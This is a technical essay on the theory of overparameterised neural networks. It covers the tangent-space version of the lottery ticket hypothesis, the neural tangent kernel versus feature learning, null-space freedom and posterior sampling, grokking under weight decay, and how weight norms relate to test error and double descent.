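The lottery ticket hypothesis is about what a random network contains before training. In its popular form, a small part of the network is already decent at the task, and training strengthens that part while damping the rest. johnswentworth (2021), in *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that a random network contains anything as elaborate as a dog detector. The post proposes a different set of tickets: all the functions

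f(x; θ₀) + g(x)ᵀΔ

that the linearised network can produce as Δ varies. It calls this set the parameter tangent space. The random start determines the set, and training then solves n linear equations for Δ, which discards every ticket that does not match the data.

The post is based on the observation that the weights of large networks change very little in training. For the scaling used above, the ratio √(2n/p) explains this. Gradient descent on the linearised network reaches the remaining ticket with the shortest Δ, whereas the post describes training as an effectively random choice among the remaining tickets.

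The original lottery ticket experiments showed that certain subnetworks, when trained alone, reach an accuracy similar to the full network's. As the commenter Daniel Filan pointed out, this doesn't establish the popular claim that ordinary training finds and strengthens those subnetworks.

Several readers took the post to mean that one gradient step from the start would be enough. johnswentworth replied that training on the linearised network is equivalent to one step of Newton's method, which solves a linear system at once, and that gradient descent generally needs many steps to solve it. The commenter p.b. objected with an example where one data point A is labelled −1 and a hundred copies of a data point B are labelled +1. The initial gradient points a hundred times more strongly towards fitting B, so no single step along it fits both.

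The objection is correct about the gradient but does not rule out a solution in the tangent space. Suppose the starting predictions are zero, and the feature vectors of A and B, a and b, are perpendicular and have length 1. The first gradient step is η(100b − a). With η = 0.01, this step fits B exactly and removes 1% of the error on A. From then on, B contributes nothing to the gradient, and each step removes 1% of the remaining error on A. After about 460 steps, 99% of the error on A is gone. The total change approaches b − a, the minimum-norm solution of the two equations.

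A plain Newton step fails in an underdetermined system because the matrix JᵀJ is not invertible, a difficulty johnswentworth mentions. Using the pseudoinverse instead gives the step J⁺(y − f(θ₀)), which equals the total change in the weights when gradient descent on the linearised network converges from θ₀. A single gradient step comes close to this only when JJᵀ is nearly a multiple of the identity, as with a great many independent features.

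*NTK/GP models of neural nets can't learn features*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, raises the more serious objection that the linearised picture leaves out feature learning, the process by which hidden neurons come to detect useful things such as curves or cats. Training a very wide network under the 1/√m scaling changes the final sum appreciably, but it changes each hidden neuron's output only by an amount of order 1/√m. A neuron that does not detect cats at the start will therefore not detect them at the end.

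In the discussion that followed, johnswentworth questioned whether this held beyond a single gradient step. The reply's author answered that the original mathematical analysis of the tangent kernel covers any number of steps. johnswentworth accepted the proof but not the interpretation, because a feature might be a combination of many neurons instead of a single one. The network's output, for example, is a combination that does change, because the small changes in the neurons line up with the output weights. For a combination with random weights of the same total size, the changes mostly cancel and leave something of order 1/√m. The reply's author conceded that some combinations change, but pointed out that the kernel, which governs all further learning in this regime, stays the same.

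The consequences are clearest when a network trained on one task then learns a second. In the linearised model, training on the second task ends at the solution nearest to the weights left by the first. Any weight changes from the first task that lie in the null space of the second task's equations therefore survive, and they can help or harm predictions. But the features stay as they were at random initialisation, so training on the first task doesn't improve the features available to the second. Successful transfer between tasks that share only useful features, such as eyes in pictures of different animals, is therefore evidence against the linearised model as a full account of real networks.

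### The same network in two regimes

The theorems above depend on how the network's output is scaled, and not only on how many weights it has. Take the linear model again, with output divided by √p and zero starting predictions, and multiply the output by a constant c. The features become c times larger, so the shortest correction becomes c times shorter, and the relative move is about

√(n/p)/c.

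With c = 1, the distance the weights move shrinks as the model grows, while with c = 1/√p it is about √n for every p. A linear model makes the same predictions either way, apart from the effect of the starting weights. In a neural network, moving as far as √n takes the weights outside the region where the linear approximation holds.

For two-layer networks, the corresponding change is to divide the sum over neurons by m instead of √m, so the output is an average. This is called "mean-field" scaling because physicists' methods for averages over many particles apply to it. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin prove that under this scaling the relative move stays above zero even in the limit of infinite width. For Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, with n at least d, the relative move lies between constant multiples of √(d/n) and √(n/d). Closing the gap between these bounds is an open problem. Under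 mean-field scaling the kernel changes during training, so the features do too.

The opposite change keeps even a modest network close to linear. The three prove that if the network starts with zero output and c is large, slightly more than n log n weights, up to a constant, are enough for it to follow its linear approximation, instead of far more than n². The gap between its predictions and the linearised network's then falls like 1/c.

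A model with only six weights can show both regimes. It solves x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ = 9, with each unknown xᵢ written as θᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². All six weights start at the same value, so θ starts at zero. Gradient descent with very small steps gives the following results.

| Starting value of each weight | Solution reached | Change in u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00, 2.00) | grows by 0.5% |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.02, 2.02) | grows by 56% |
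| 0.1 | (0.15, 2.21, 2.21) | grows 15-fold |
| 0.01 | (0.015, 2.25, 2.25) | grows 150-fold |

When the weights start large, they barely move, and training reaches the minimum-norm solution θ̂. When they start small, they grow many times over, and training reaches a solution in which the first unknown is close to zero. Every row has the same number of weights, so a small relative move is a feature of one training regime, and the regime also affects which solution training finds.

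Greg Yang derived an infinite-width limit for many kinds of networks in which the hidden features change during training. *NTK/GP models of neural nets can't learn features* describes it as the best theory of feature learning at the time. Yang's infinite-width networks outperformed both ordinary finite networks and the fixed-kernel limits, but the calculations were so demanding that the experiments were limited to networks with very few layers or with linear activations. A deep network approaches a fixed kernel only if its width grows much faster than its depth, so making it both deeper and wider does not necessarily bring it closer to its linear approximation.

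Researchers still disagree about how much the performance of real networks depends on leaving the linear regime. In early comparisons, fixed tangent kernels did somewhat worse than ordinary networks on simple tasks. *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) attributes at least part of the gap to the optimiser. Standard infinite-width models are based on plain gradient descent, and in that paper's experiments a version based on Adam-like training closed the gap.

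On other tasks the gap is too large for this to be a likely explanation. Göring, London and colleagues report in *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* that networks sometimes beat kernel methods by orders of magnitude, for example on staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term builds on the one before. They attribute the advantage to learned features, but also find that existing theories mostly measure how strongly the features change rather than how good the new ones are. A network whose weights move far has left the linear regime, but has not necessarily learned more useful features.

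## How much freedom is left in the null space, and what does it cost?

With 100 equations in 10,000 unknowns, the solutions form an affine subspace of 9,900 dimensions. Each solution is θ̂ plus a null-space vector z. All of them have zero training error because Xz = 0, but their predictions on a new input x differ from θ̂'s by xᵀz.

### The cost of moving away from θ̂

In an isotropic design with variance 1, the excess risk is the squared distance from the true weights θ*. With P the projection onto the null space, it splits as before into a null-space part and a row-space part:

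‖θ̂ + z − θ*‖² = ‖z − Pθ*‖² + ‖X⁺ε‖².

Expanding the first term shows that the displacement z changes the excess risk by

‖z‖² − 2zᵀθ*.

Replacing z with −z reverses the sign of the second term and leaves the first unchanged. A displacement whose direction is unrelated to θ* therefore adds ‖z‖² on average.

A null-space displacement in the right direction can reduce the excess risk. For example, the equation x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ = 9, with true weights (9, 0, 0) and no noise, has the minimum-norm solution (1, 2, 2), whose excess risk is 72. Adding z = (8, −2, −2) gives the true weights and reduces the excess risk to zero, while subtracting z gives (−7, 4, 4) and raises it to 288. The data don't favour either direction, and the average of the two risks is 144, which is the original 72 plus ‖z‖² = 72.

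Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, prove a version for large systems. They take a vector of length r in a random direction, project it onto the null space and add the result to θ̂. If n/p tends to γ, the expected excess risk approaches

(1 − γ)‖θ*‖² + (1 − γ)r² + σ²γ/(1 − γ).

The projection keeps a fraction 1 − γ of r², so the middle term is the average of ‖z‖². For features with a general covariance Σ, moving the solution by z changes the prediction by zᵀΣz in mean square, so moving in directions where the features hardly vary has little effect.

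In the same paper, Muscarnera and colleagues looked for this effect in neural networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They varied the size of the starting weights, which gave the fitted networks different weight norms. In both cases the test loss rose roughly as the third power of the norm, whereas in the linear model the exponent is at most about 2. They attribute the difference to the loss function, the architecture and the data. The size of the starting weights also affects how far the features change in training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the norm. In their small language models the link was weaker, and Adam could reach lower norms with a worse validation loss.

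### What a typical solution looks like

The minimum-norm solution is a very unusual member of the solution set. To describe a typical solution, we need a probability distribution over the unknowns θ. Suppose their prior is independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². Conditioning this prior on Xθ = y gives the posterior.

Rotate the axes so that the first n span the row space and the other p − n span the null space. The coordinates are still independent Gaussians. The equations fix the first n at their values in θ̂ and carry no information about the rest. A draw from the posterior is therefore

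θ = θ̂ + Pg,

where g is a fresh draw from the prior. Its mean squared length is ‖θ̂‖² + τ²(p − n). For 100 right-hand sides of typical size 1, 10,000 unknowns and τ = 1, ‖θ̂‖² is about 0.01 and the null-space part adds 9,900. A typical solution is then about 1,000 times as long as the shortest one.

As the previous section showed, gradient descent from a start θ₀ ends at θ̂ + Pθ₀. If θ₀ is drawn from the prior, this endpoint is an exact sample from the posterior. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) calls this procedure "sample-then-optimise" and credits it to Matthews and colleagues.

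How well such a sample predicts depends on the prior's scale. The table gives the expected excess risk for 100 noiseless data points, 1,000 isotropic features of variance 1 and true weights of length 1. Predicting zero everywhere has an excess risk of 1, and θ̂ has 0.9.

| Typical length of the starting weights | One trained solution | Average of 10 | Average of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.900 |
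| 1 | 1.80 | 0.99 | 0.901 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 9.9 | 0.99 |

A short starting vector adds almost no prediction error, but a long one ruins the predictions even though the solution still fits the training data perfectly. In this example, a single trained solution predicts better than always guessing zero only if the starting vector is less than about a third as long as θ*.

Starting weights with the same norm as θ* double the excess risk. This happens whenever the prior is correct and the labels are noiseless, because the true weights and the trained weights are then independent draws from the same posterior. The mean squared distance between two such draws is twice the mean squared distance from either one to the posterior mean.

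Averaging removes the penalty because the null-space parts of independently trained solutions point in unrelated directions. Averaging K solutions divides the mean squared length of the null-space part by K, and as K grows the average approaches θ̂, the posterior mean. In a linear model, averaging the predictions has the same effect as averaging the weights. For very wide networks trained on squared error, He and colleagues similarly split the trained function into a fixed mean and a random part that comes from the starting function.

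Unequal feature variances can make even a single typical solution accurate. The random null-space part adds τ²Tr(PΣ) to the excess risk on average, which in large systems is about τ²nλₙ, where λₙ is the effective ridge. For ten directions of variance 9, 10,000 directions of variance 0.0001 and 100 data points, λₙ is about 0.011. With τ = 1, the predictions have variance 91 before training, and afterwards the null-space part adds only about 1.1 to the excess risk. The 9,910 free dimensions add little error here because the data determine nearly everything that affects the predictions.

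### Does training sample from a Bayesian posterior?

Another LessWrong post, *How To Think About Overparameterized Models* (johnswentworth, 2021), makes the much broader claim that training a large network is approximately the same as sampling from a Bayesian posterior, with the distribution of starting weights as the prior. If so, good generalisation must come mainly from the prior and the architecture.

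The post assumes that training takes the weights to the nearest point on the surface of perfect fits. The chance of ending near a given point then depends on the volume of starting weights for which that point is the nearest perfect fit, and on the average prior density in that volume. The post treats the volume as constant and the average density as proportional to the density at the end point. It calls these approximations "hand-wavy".

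The conclusion holds exactly for a linear model whose starting point is drawn from a Gaussian with equal variances. The solution set is flat, so every solution is the closest one for an equally large region of starting points. The Gaussian density also factors into a row-space part and a null-space part, and averaging over the row-space part gives the same constant for every solution.

Other random starts break the equality, as the post's examples show. The first example fits a slope c to 100 data points with a separate noise parameter ξᵢ for each point, so that yᵢ = cxᵢ + ξᵢ. When all 101 parameters start as standard Gaussians, the trained slope is an exact posterior sample. The second example replaces each ξᵢ with a scaled sum of 100 parameters that start uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Each of these parameters has variance 1/3, while c still has variance 1. Gradient descent then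 shrinks the slope as much as a ridge penalty of 3 would, whereas the penalty under Bayes' rule is 1. With 100 data points the difference is small. The two trained slopes were 1.046 and 1.031, compared with 1.010 from ordinary regression and a true value of 1.

In a linear model, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest its starting point, even though it follows the local slope and doesn't store where it started. In a nonlinear model it need not, as one commenter objected. For example, suppose a model with two weights u and v predicts uv and is trained on the single label 1. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − v² constant, so from (0.5, 0) it ends at about (1.06, 0.94), while the nearest solution is about (1.15, 0.87).

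The distribution of end points changes too. When this model is trained from a standard Gaussian start, one weight ends up more than twice the size of the other in 29% of runs. Conditioning the same Gaussian on uv = 1 gives 44%. The post's rule, which restricts the prior density to the surface, gives 51%. It differs from conditioning because, on a curved surface, Bayes' rule also divides the density by the length of the output's gradient.

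Another commenter questioned whether a perfect fit is desirable. In the slope example, the parameters ξᵢ act as a lookup table for the noise in each measurement. If the same x comes up again on a different day, the model still adds the old noise to its prediction, so the expected squared error there is at least twice the noise variance. The objection applies to θ̂ as much as to a typical solution, because every exact fit contains X⁺ε. It concerns the posterior's assumption that the labels are free of noise. He et al. describe a remedy for linear models. Adding fresh noise to the labels and penalising the distance from the random start makes the end point a sample from a posterior that allows for noise.

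The training of wide neural networks is nearly linear, so they provide a harder test of whether training samples from a posterior. If only the last layer learns, the network is a linear model with random features, and training gives an exact posterior sample in the infinite-width limit. If all layers learn, it does not, even in that limit. An infinitely wide network starts as a sample from a Gaussian process with one kernel, but its training follows the neural tangent kernel, which is larger because it includes the earlier layers. He et al. note that the trained network is a posterior sample only if the two kernels are multiples of each other. They make the kernels match by adding a random function that supplies the missing variance and stays fixed during training.

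According to the post, stochastic gradient descent should diffuse somewhat along the solution surface. This does not happen in a linear model, because every mini-batch gradient lies in the row space, so all the randomness in z comes from the initialisation. Other work derives a posterior from the gradient noise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists the usual assumptions: small steps, small batches, and gradient noise that varies slowly with the weights. Under these assumptions, the long-run distribution is a tempered posterior, whose spread depends on a temperature set by the step size and batch size. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, derive a similar result for late training, with a correction for regions that the optimiser cannot easily reach.

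johnswentworth relied on experiments by Mingard and colleagues, which suggested that stochastic gradient descent is roughly a Bayesian sampler. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, consider the strong form of the claim "likely false" for real networks. Within a single low-loss region, they argue, common optimisers do not follow the posterior density. They endorse a weaker version, in which the chance of ending in one region instead of another is proportional to its prior volume.

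### Weight decay and delayed generalisation

The null-space part of the start need not be permanent. Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where λ now stands for its strength. If the data term is ‖Xθ − y‖²/(2n), it has no gradient in the null space, so each step of size η just multiplies the null-space part by 1 − ηλ. After t steps,

zₜ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗz₀ ≈ e^(−ηλt)z₀.

Fitting the data takes on the order of n/(ηs²) steps, where s is the smallest singular value of X, while removing z takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. When λ is small, the model fits its training data long before the random start has faded, and the test error stays high until it fades.

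Power and colleagues named such a delay grokking in 2022, after they trained small networks on arithmetic tasks and saw good predictions on unseen examples appear long after a perfect fit. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that linear regression with noiseless labels also goes through an early fit, a long period of bad predictions and eventual success. The delay grows in proportion to 1/λ but only logarithmically with the variance of the starting weights.

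Their standard experiment has 100 data points and 1,000 features of variance 1/1,000, with standard Gaussian starting weights, η = 1 and λ = 10⁻⁴. The proven bounds imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps and that the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. According to the formula for zₜ, the test error actually drops near step 23,000. Reducing λ tenfold would delay the drop to about step 230,000.

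A model can pass the test-error threshold here without learning the true weights. The true weights have length 1, so a model that always predicts zero has a test error of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. The late improvement shows that the random start has faded, but it is little evidence that the model has learned the true weights. Weight decay brings the weights close to θ̂, whose test error in this example is about 0.0009.

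Nonlinear networks follow a similar two-stage path. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, study gradient flow as λ tends to zero. The weights first follow the path they would take without weight decay, until they reach a surface of stationary points. Then, at times of order 1/λ, they drift along that surface in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. In the linear case, the drift is a straight line from θ̂ + z to θ̂. The theorem requires a smooth surface of local minima and a path that stays bounded without weight decay, which excludes classification problems that the network can separate perfectly. Boursier and colleagues stress that the theorem does not cover test error, so the drift explains grokking only where a smaller norm improves predictions.

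Momentum can shorten the wait. In the null space, gradient descent with momentum behaves like a mass on a spring with friction, and weight decay supplies the spring. Too little friction makes the weights oscillate around zero, and too much makes them creep. At the boundary, called critical damping, z shrinks on a time scale of 1/√λ instead of 1/λ. Muscarnera and colleagues show that the matching momentum coefficient is

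β = 1 − 2√(λη),

and that the number of steps falls from order 1/(λη) to order 1/√(λη). For λ = 10⁻⁴ and η = 1, β is 0.98. In the linear experiment above, the null-space part would then fade within about 400 steps after the fit instead of about 23,000.

Their optimiser first fits the data without weight decay, then switches to critically damped momentum. With a fixed training budget, it reached 95% test accuracy on modular addition, a standard grokking task, compared with 70% for Adam. On a leukaemia data set with far more measurements than patients, it reached 80%, while the other methods reached 56–57%. The gains shrank as the amount of data grew. In language-model training, the switch lowered validation loss only slightly further.

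The Euclidean norm is also not always the right one to reduce. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, study noiseless problems with far more features (p) than data points (n), in which only about n/(2 log(p/n)) of the true weights are non-zero. They construct a family of norms that mix the sum of absolute values with the largest absolute value. As the mixture crosses a threshold, the test error of the fitted solution jumps from almost zero to that of predicting zero everywhere, while the training error stays negligible. The true weights lie in the solution set throughout. The Euclidean minimum-norm solution keeps only a share n/p of the true weights on average, so in this setting weight decay would remove the random start but still leave a nearly useless model.

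### Room for a second task

The same freedom becomes useful when the weights must later fit other data. Suppose the weights solve task A exactly, and gradient descent then moves them to the nearest solution of task B, which has n independent Gaussian rows of its own. If the features have variance 1, the labels have typical size 1, and p is much larger than n, the weights move a distance of about √(n/p). The direction of this move is nearly unrelated to the rows of A, so each prediction on A's training data also changes by about √(n/p). For n = 100 and p = 10,000, the mean squared error on A rises from zero to about 0.01, or 1% of the labels' mean square.

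Restricting the change to the null space of A's equations avoids even this damage. Task B then has p − n dimensions available instead of p, which makes the mean squared length of the change only about 1% larger. In principle, 10,000 unknowns have room for 100 such tasks.

Goldfarb and Hand (2025) ask the corresponding question about new inputs in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*. Their labels depend on d hidden factors, with d at most n, and the model's inputs are p noisy combinations of those factors. Task B has the same labels as task A, but a random rotation scrambles its features. This imitates a common benchmark in which the second task shuffles the pixels of every image.

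They measure risk on task A relative to predicting zero. With high probability, it is at most

72√(d/n) + 18n/p

after training on A, and at most

72√(d/n) + 96√(n/p)

after training on B as well. The theorem requires p to be at least 20n and the hidden factors not to be too faint. As p grows, the share of the original learning that training on B destroys is at most of order √(n/p), so forgetting disappears in the limit. The risk itself does not, because n data points determine the effect of d factors only up to an error that the first term bounds.

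The theorem's constants are too large to give a useful bound for models of ordinary size. It guarantees that the final model does better than predicting zero only when p exceeds about 760 million times d. The proof shows how forgetting scales, but actual forgetting may be far smaller than the bound.

### Curved solution surfaces

A nonlinear network that fits its data also satisfies n equations, f(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ, but its solutions usually form a curved surface. If the Jacobian J at a solution has independent rows, then by the implicit function theorem the nearby solutions form a smooth surface of dimension p − n. The tangent space at that solution is the null space of J, which changes from point to point.

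When a network has several outputs, each output adds one equation per data point. In one experiment, Muscarnera and colleagues trained a network with about 1.46 million weights on at most 500 digit images. Fixing ten outputs for each image gives at most 5,000 equations and leaves at least 1.455 million free dimensions. This count applies only when there are more weights than equations, and *Current Neural Networks Are Not Overparametrized* (2025) argues that essentially no networks in practical use meet this condition.

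The free dimensions are also flat directions of the loss. For the squared error ½‖f(θ) − y‖², the matrix of second derivatives at an exact fit is JᵀJ, which has the same rank as J. With independent rows, n directions curve upwards and p − n are flat. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a 2022 LessWrong post, shows that there can be more flat directions only when the output gradients for different training inputs are linearly dependent. The post suggests that this usually happens when a network discards information that distinguishes its inputs, and that training reaches such solutions from a larger region of starting weights.

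The solution surface can be larger when the gradients are dependent, but it is not always. For example, the spheres of radius 1 centred at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) give two equations in three unknowns and touch only at the origin. Their gradients there are parallel, so the null space has two dimensions, but the solution set is a single point.

The evidence for the rest of the proposal is weak. Commenters objected that dependent gradients may simply reflect redundant data. In the post's experiments, on networks with about 20 weights and four data points, the dimension of the solution surface poorly predicted which solution training found. Further tests on very small data sets suggested that solutions with extra flat directions become rarer as a network gains weights.

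Scherlis and Belrose measure volume instead of counting dimensions. They estimate the probability that random starting weights would fall in a connected neighbourhood around a trained network where the outputs are nearly the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, this probability is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Networks that overfit had smaller neighbourhoods than those that generalised, which fits the view that training tends to find solutions with larger neighbourhoods.

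## Does a smaller norm mean better predictions?

As the number of unknowns grows, the minimum-norm solution gets shorter, but its predictions can get better or worse. For an isotropic Gaussian design, the excess risk of θ̂ is its squared distance from the true weights θ*. The row space captures an average share n/p of ‖θ*‖², and fitting the noise adds σ²n/(p − n − 1). For p ≥ n + 2, the mean excess risk is therefore

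(1 − n/p)‖θ*‖² + σ²n/(p − n − 1).

The first term comes from the part of the signal θ* that lies in the null space, which θ̂ replaces with zero. The second comes from the noise that θ̂ fits.

The mean squared norm contains the same noise term, but its signal term is (n/p)‖θ*‖², the part of the signal that θ̂ retains. As p grows, this signal term shrinks and the error from lost signal grows by the same amount. A falling norm therefore means better predictions only when the noise term falls by more than the signal term.

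The table shows both effects for n = 100, ‖θ*‖² = 10 and σ² = 1.

| Unknowns p | Lost signal | Absorbed noise | Excess risk | Mean of ‖θ̂‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.20 | 100 | 100.2 | 109.8 |
| 110 | 0.91 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| 148 | 3.24 | 2.13 | 5.37 | 8.88 |
| 200 | 5.00 | 1.01 | 6.01 | 6.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.00 | 0.11 | 9.11 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 9.90 | 0.01 | 9.91 | 0.11 |

Always predicting zero has an excess risk of 10. The minimum-norm solution does better than that from p = 113 onwards and is best at p = 148. After that the norm keeps falling, but the predictions get worse, with the excess risk rising back towards 10.

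Setting the derivative of the risk to zero gives the best p, as Ju, Lin and Liu note in *Overfitting Can Be Harmless for Basis Pursuit, But Only to a Degree*:

p = (n + 1)‖θ*‖/(‖θ*‖ − σ).

The risk at this minimum is about 2‖θ*‖σ − σ², which does not depend on n. If the noise is at least as strong as the signal (σ ≥ ‖θ*‖), there is no such minimum, and the solution predicts worse than the zero vector for every p.

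For a fixed p, more data can also increase the risk. With 200 unknowns, the risk rises from 5.4 at n = 136 to 21.6 at n = 190 because the extra equations bring the system close to the interpolation threshold.

A ridge penalty changes the relation between norm and error. Wang and colleagues show that with the best penalty, λ = pσ²/‖θ*‖², the excess risk of an isotropic design is

‖θ*‖² − ‖θ_λ‖²

in large systems. At p = 110, this penalty cuts the squared norm from 20.2 to 6.9 and the risk from 12.0 to 3.1, so shortening the solution helps a great deal. But if we compare well-tuned models of different sizes, a smaller norm always goes with a larger error. At p = 1,000 the squared norm is 0.9 and the risk is 9.1.

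In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) warns against drawing broad conclusions from the error's return to that of predicting zero. The result holds for one estimator in an isotropic linear model, whereas deep networks can learn features and exploit structure in their inputs.

The choice of norm matters too. Ju and colleagues compare θ̂ with basis pursuit, which picks the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. When only a few true weights are non-zero, their bound on basis pursuit's error does not grow with signal strength. The bound falls slowly, roughly as a power of 1/log p, until p is exponentially large in n. Eventually some useless features resemble the useful ones so closely that basis pursuit uses them instead, and its error also returns to that of predicting zero. The constants in the theorem are so large that it needs about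 100,000 data points even with a single non-zero weight, but the same pattern appeared in simulations with 500 data points.

### Double descent

In the table above, ‖θ*‖ stays fixed while p changes, so each row is a different learning problem, with the same total signal spread over more weights. By contrast, someone who adds features to a model is still solving the same problem.

Belkin and colleagues analyse this case exactly. The labels depend on D independent Gaussian features, and the regression uses p of them, chosen at random. As before, the unused features act as extra noise. If the used features carry q of the total ‖θ*‖², the expected excess risk for p ≥ n + 2 is

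(1 − n/p)q + (‖θ*‖² − q) + (σ² + ‖θ*‖² − q) × n/(p − n − 1).

The middle term is the signal that the model cannot express. For p ≤ n − 2, the first term disappears and p/(n − p − 1) replaces n/(p − n − 1). With random selection, q averages (p/D)‖θ*‖². The next table uses D = 1,000 and keeps the other values the same.

| Features used p | Excess risk | Mean of ‖θ̂‖² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 20.2 | 11.2 |
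| 90 | 110 | 102 |
| 110 | 119 | 111 |
| 200 | 18.1 | 10.1 |
| 500 | 10.5 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 9.11 | 1.11 |

The risk rises to infinity around p = n, then keeps falling as p increases. Near p = n, an exact fit divides the noise by singular values close to zero. With larger p, the model can fit the same noise with much smaller weights and can also represent more of the signal.

At p = 1,000, this model is the same as the one in the first table, with a risk of 9.11 and a squared norm of 1.11. As p grows from 200 to 1,000, the norm falls in both tables, but the risk rises from 6.0 to 9.1 in one and falls from 18.1 to 9.1 in the other. We therefore can't tell from the norm alone whether a larger model will predict better.

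Belkin and colleagues prove that using all D features is the best choice whenever

‖θ*‖²/σ² > D/(D − n − 1).

In this example, the left side is 10 and the right side is about 1.11. Even so, the model needs 601 features to beat predicting zero, and using all 1,000 improves on predicting zero by only 9%.

The benefit also depends on having no way to tell which features are useful. Belkin and colleagues contrast random selection with a "prescient" rule that adds the features with the largest true weights first. Their example has 40 data points, 100 features, a total squared weight of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, and the squared weights fall off as 1/j². Their formula gives an expected squared error, including noise, of 0.12 with the best 14 features and 0.67 with all 100. Under random selection, 0.67 is the lowest error for any number of features. Overparameterisation is attractive in this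 setting when many features are useful but each is too weak to identify.

In the full "double descent" curve, the error also falls at the start. A model with very few parameters misses most of the pattern, so adding some reduces the error. Adding more makes the model fit the noise, and the error rises to the peak at the threshold before falling again. The random-selection example above has no initial fall, because the best model below the threshold uses no features.

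Leo Breiman and David Freedman computed the risk of the Gaussian model for p ≤ n in 1983. From 1989 onwards, studies of linear models and neural networks showed parts of the curve later called double descent. In 1995 Breiman asked why neural networks with so many parameters did not overfit. Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal proposed double descent as a general pattern in 2019, after observing it in several kinds of model. Zhao stresses that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better. The older U-shaped curve is incomplete once a model can fit its data exactly.

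### Plotting error against the norm

Wang and colleagues put the squared norm on the horizontal axis instead of p. For an isotropic design this gives a hyperbola, and the derivation is short. Let L be the lost signal and A the absorbed noise. In large systems,

L = (1 − n/p)‖θ*‖² and A = σ²n/(p − n).

Multiplying them gives LA = σ²(n/p)‖θ*‖² = σ²(‖θ*‖² − L), or

L(A + σ²) = σ²‖θ*‖².

The risk is R = L + A and the squared norm is N = ‖θ*‖² − L + A. Hence R + σ² is the sum of A + σ² and L, and N − ‖θ*‖² + σ² is their difference. The square of a sum minus the square of a difference is four times the product, so

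(R + σ²)² − (N − ‖θ*‖² + σ²)² = 4σ²‖θ*‖².

With the values from the first table, this becomes R = √((N − 9)² + 40) − 1. The risk is 10 when the norm N is zero, falls to 5.3 at N = 9, and then rises. A smaller norm therefore means better predictions when N is above 9 and worse predictions when N is below 9.

Random features behave differently. The inputs, the labels and the target function stay fixed as p grows, and the model approaches the kernel interpolator, whose squared norm we call K. For features scaled by 1/√p, recall that the squared norm of the weights is

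N = K × p/(p − n),

so it exceeds K by Kn/(p − n). Using finitely many features also adds λₙKn/(p − n) to the risk, where λₙ is the effective ridge, as in the earlier calculation for random projections. The added risk is therefore λₙ times the excess norm:

R = R_∞ + λₙ(N − K),

where R_∞ is the risk of the kernel interpolator. Since λₙ, K and R_∞ do not depend on p, this is the straight line that Wang and colleagues find beyond the threshold.

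In their simulation with 100 data points, described earlier, λₙ is about 0.0037 and K about 10.8. The formula gives the following values.

| Random features p | Squared norm of the scaled weights | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 119 | 0.42 |
| 200 | 21.6 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 0.022 |
| limit | 10.8 | 0.017 |

Here a smaller norm goes with better predictions, all the way to the limit. The error does not rise again because adding random features does not spread the signal any thinner. The remaining error of 0.017 is the kernel interpolator's own error, so adding more features cannot remove it.

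Rescaling the features changes where the line ends but not its shape. Without the factor 1/√p, the risk is R_∞ + nλₙ‖θ̂‖², and the norm goes to zero while the risk still approaches R_∞.

Similar curves appeared earlier in experiments on handwritten digits. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), a review of interpolation theory, shows the norm of a random-feature model rising up to the threshold and then falling towards the norm of the kernel interpolator. The test error also peaks at the threshold. Belkin interprets the falling norm as a sign that the fitted function is getting smoother. This helps prediction if the norm measures the kind of smoothness the true function has.

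From these results, Wang and colleagues conclude that double descent does not occur when the norm is the measure of capacity. The norm goes to infinity as p approaches n from below, then decreases again once p exceeds n. The peak in the middle of the usual plot of error against p therefore becomes the right end of the plot of error against the norm, where two branches meet. On the branch for larger models, error rises with the norm, almost linearly if there is little regularisation.

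That description fits random features better than it fits the isotropic linear model, whose branch beyond the threshold turns upwards again at small norms. Wang and colleagues also conclude that, of two models with equal norm, the overparameterised one has the lower error. This agrees with their random-feature experiments, but their formulas for isotropic linear regression give the reverse. Below the threshold, the risk is N − ‖θ*‖², which is 1 at N = 11 in our example, while beyond the threshold the risk at the same norm is 5.6.

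Wang and colleagues argue that the norm has an advantage over degrees of freedom, a standard measure of how many directions a model can fit, though they do not call the norm the best measure of capacity. Degrees of freedom depend on the features but not on the labels, so they cannot reflect how much signal the model has lost, and error plotted against them still shows double descent. Wang and colleagues also find that error can fall as the norm grows. This happens in one of the five regimes they identify when they let the number of random features and the ridge penalty vary as powers of n.

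### What norm-based bounds promise

The formulas so far depend on the true weights and the noise variance, which are unknown in practice. The norm of a trained model, on the other hand, is easy to measure. A norm-based generalisation bound uses it to limit the error on new data. In a typical version, with high probability over the training data,

expected loss ≤ training loss + capacity term,

where the capacity term grows with the norm and shrinks as n grows.

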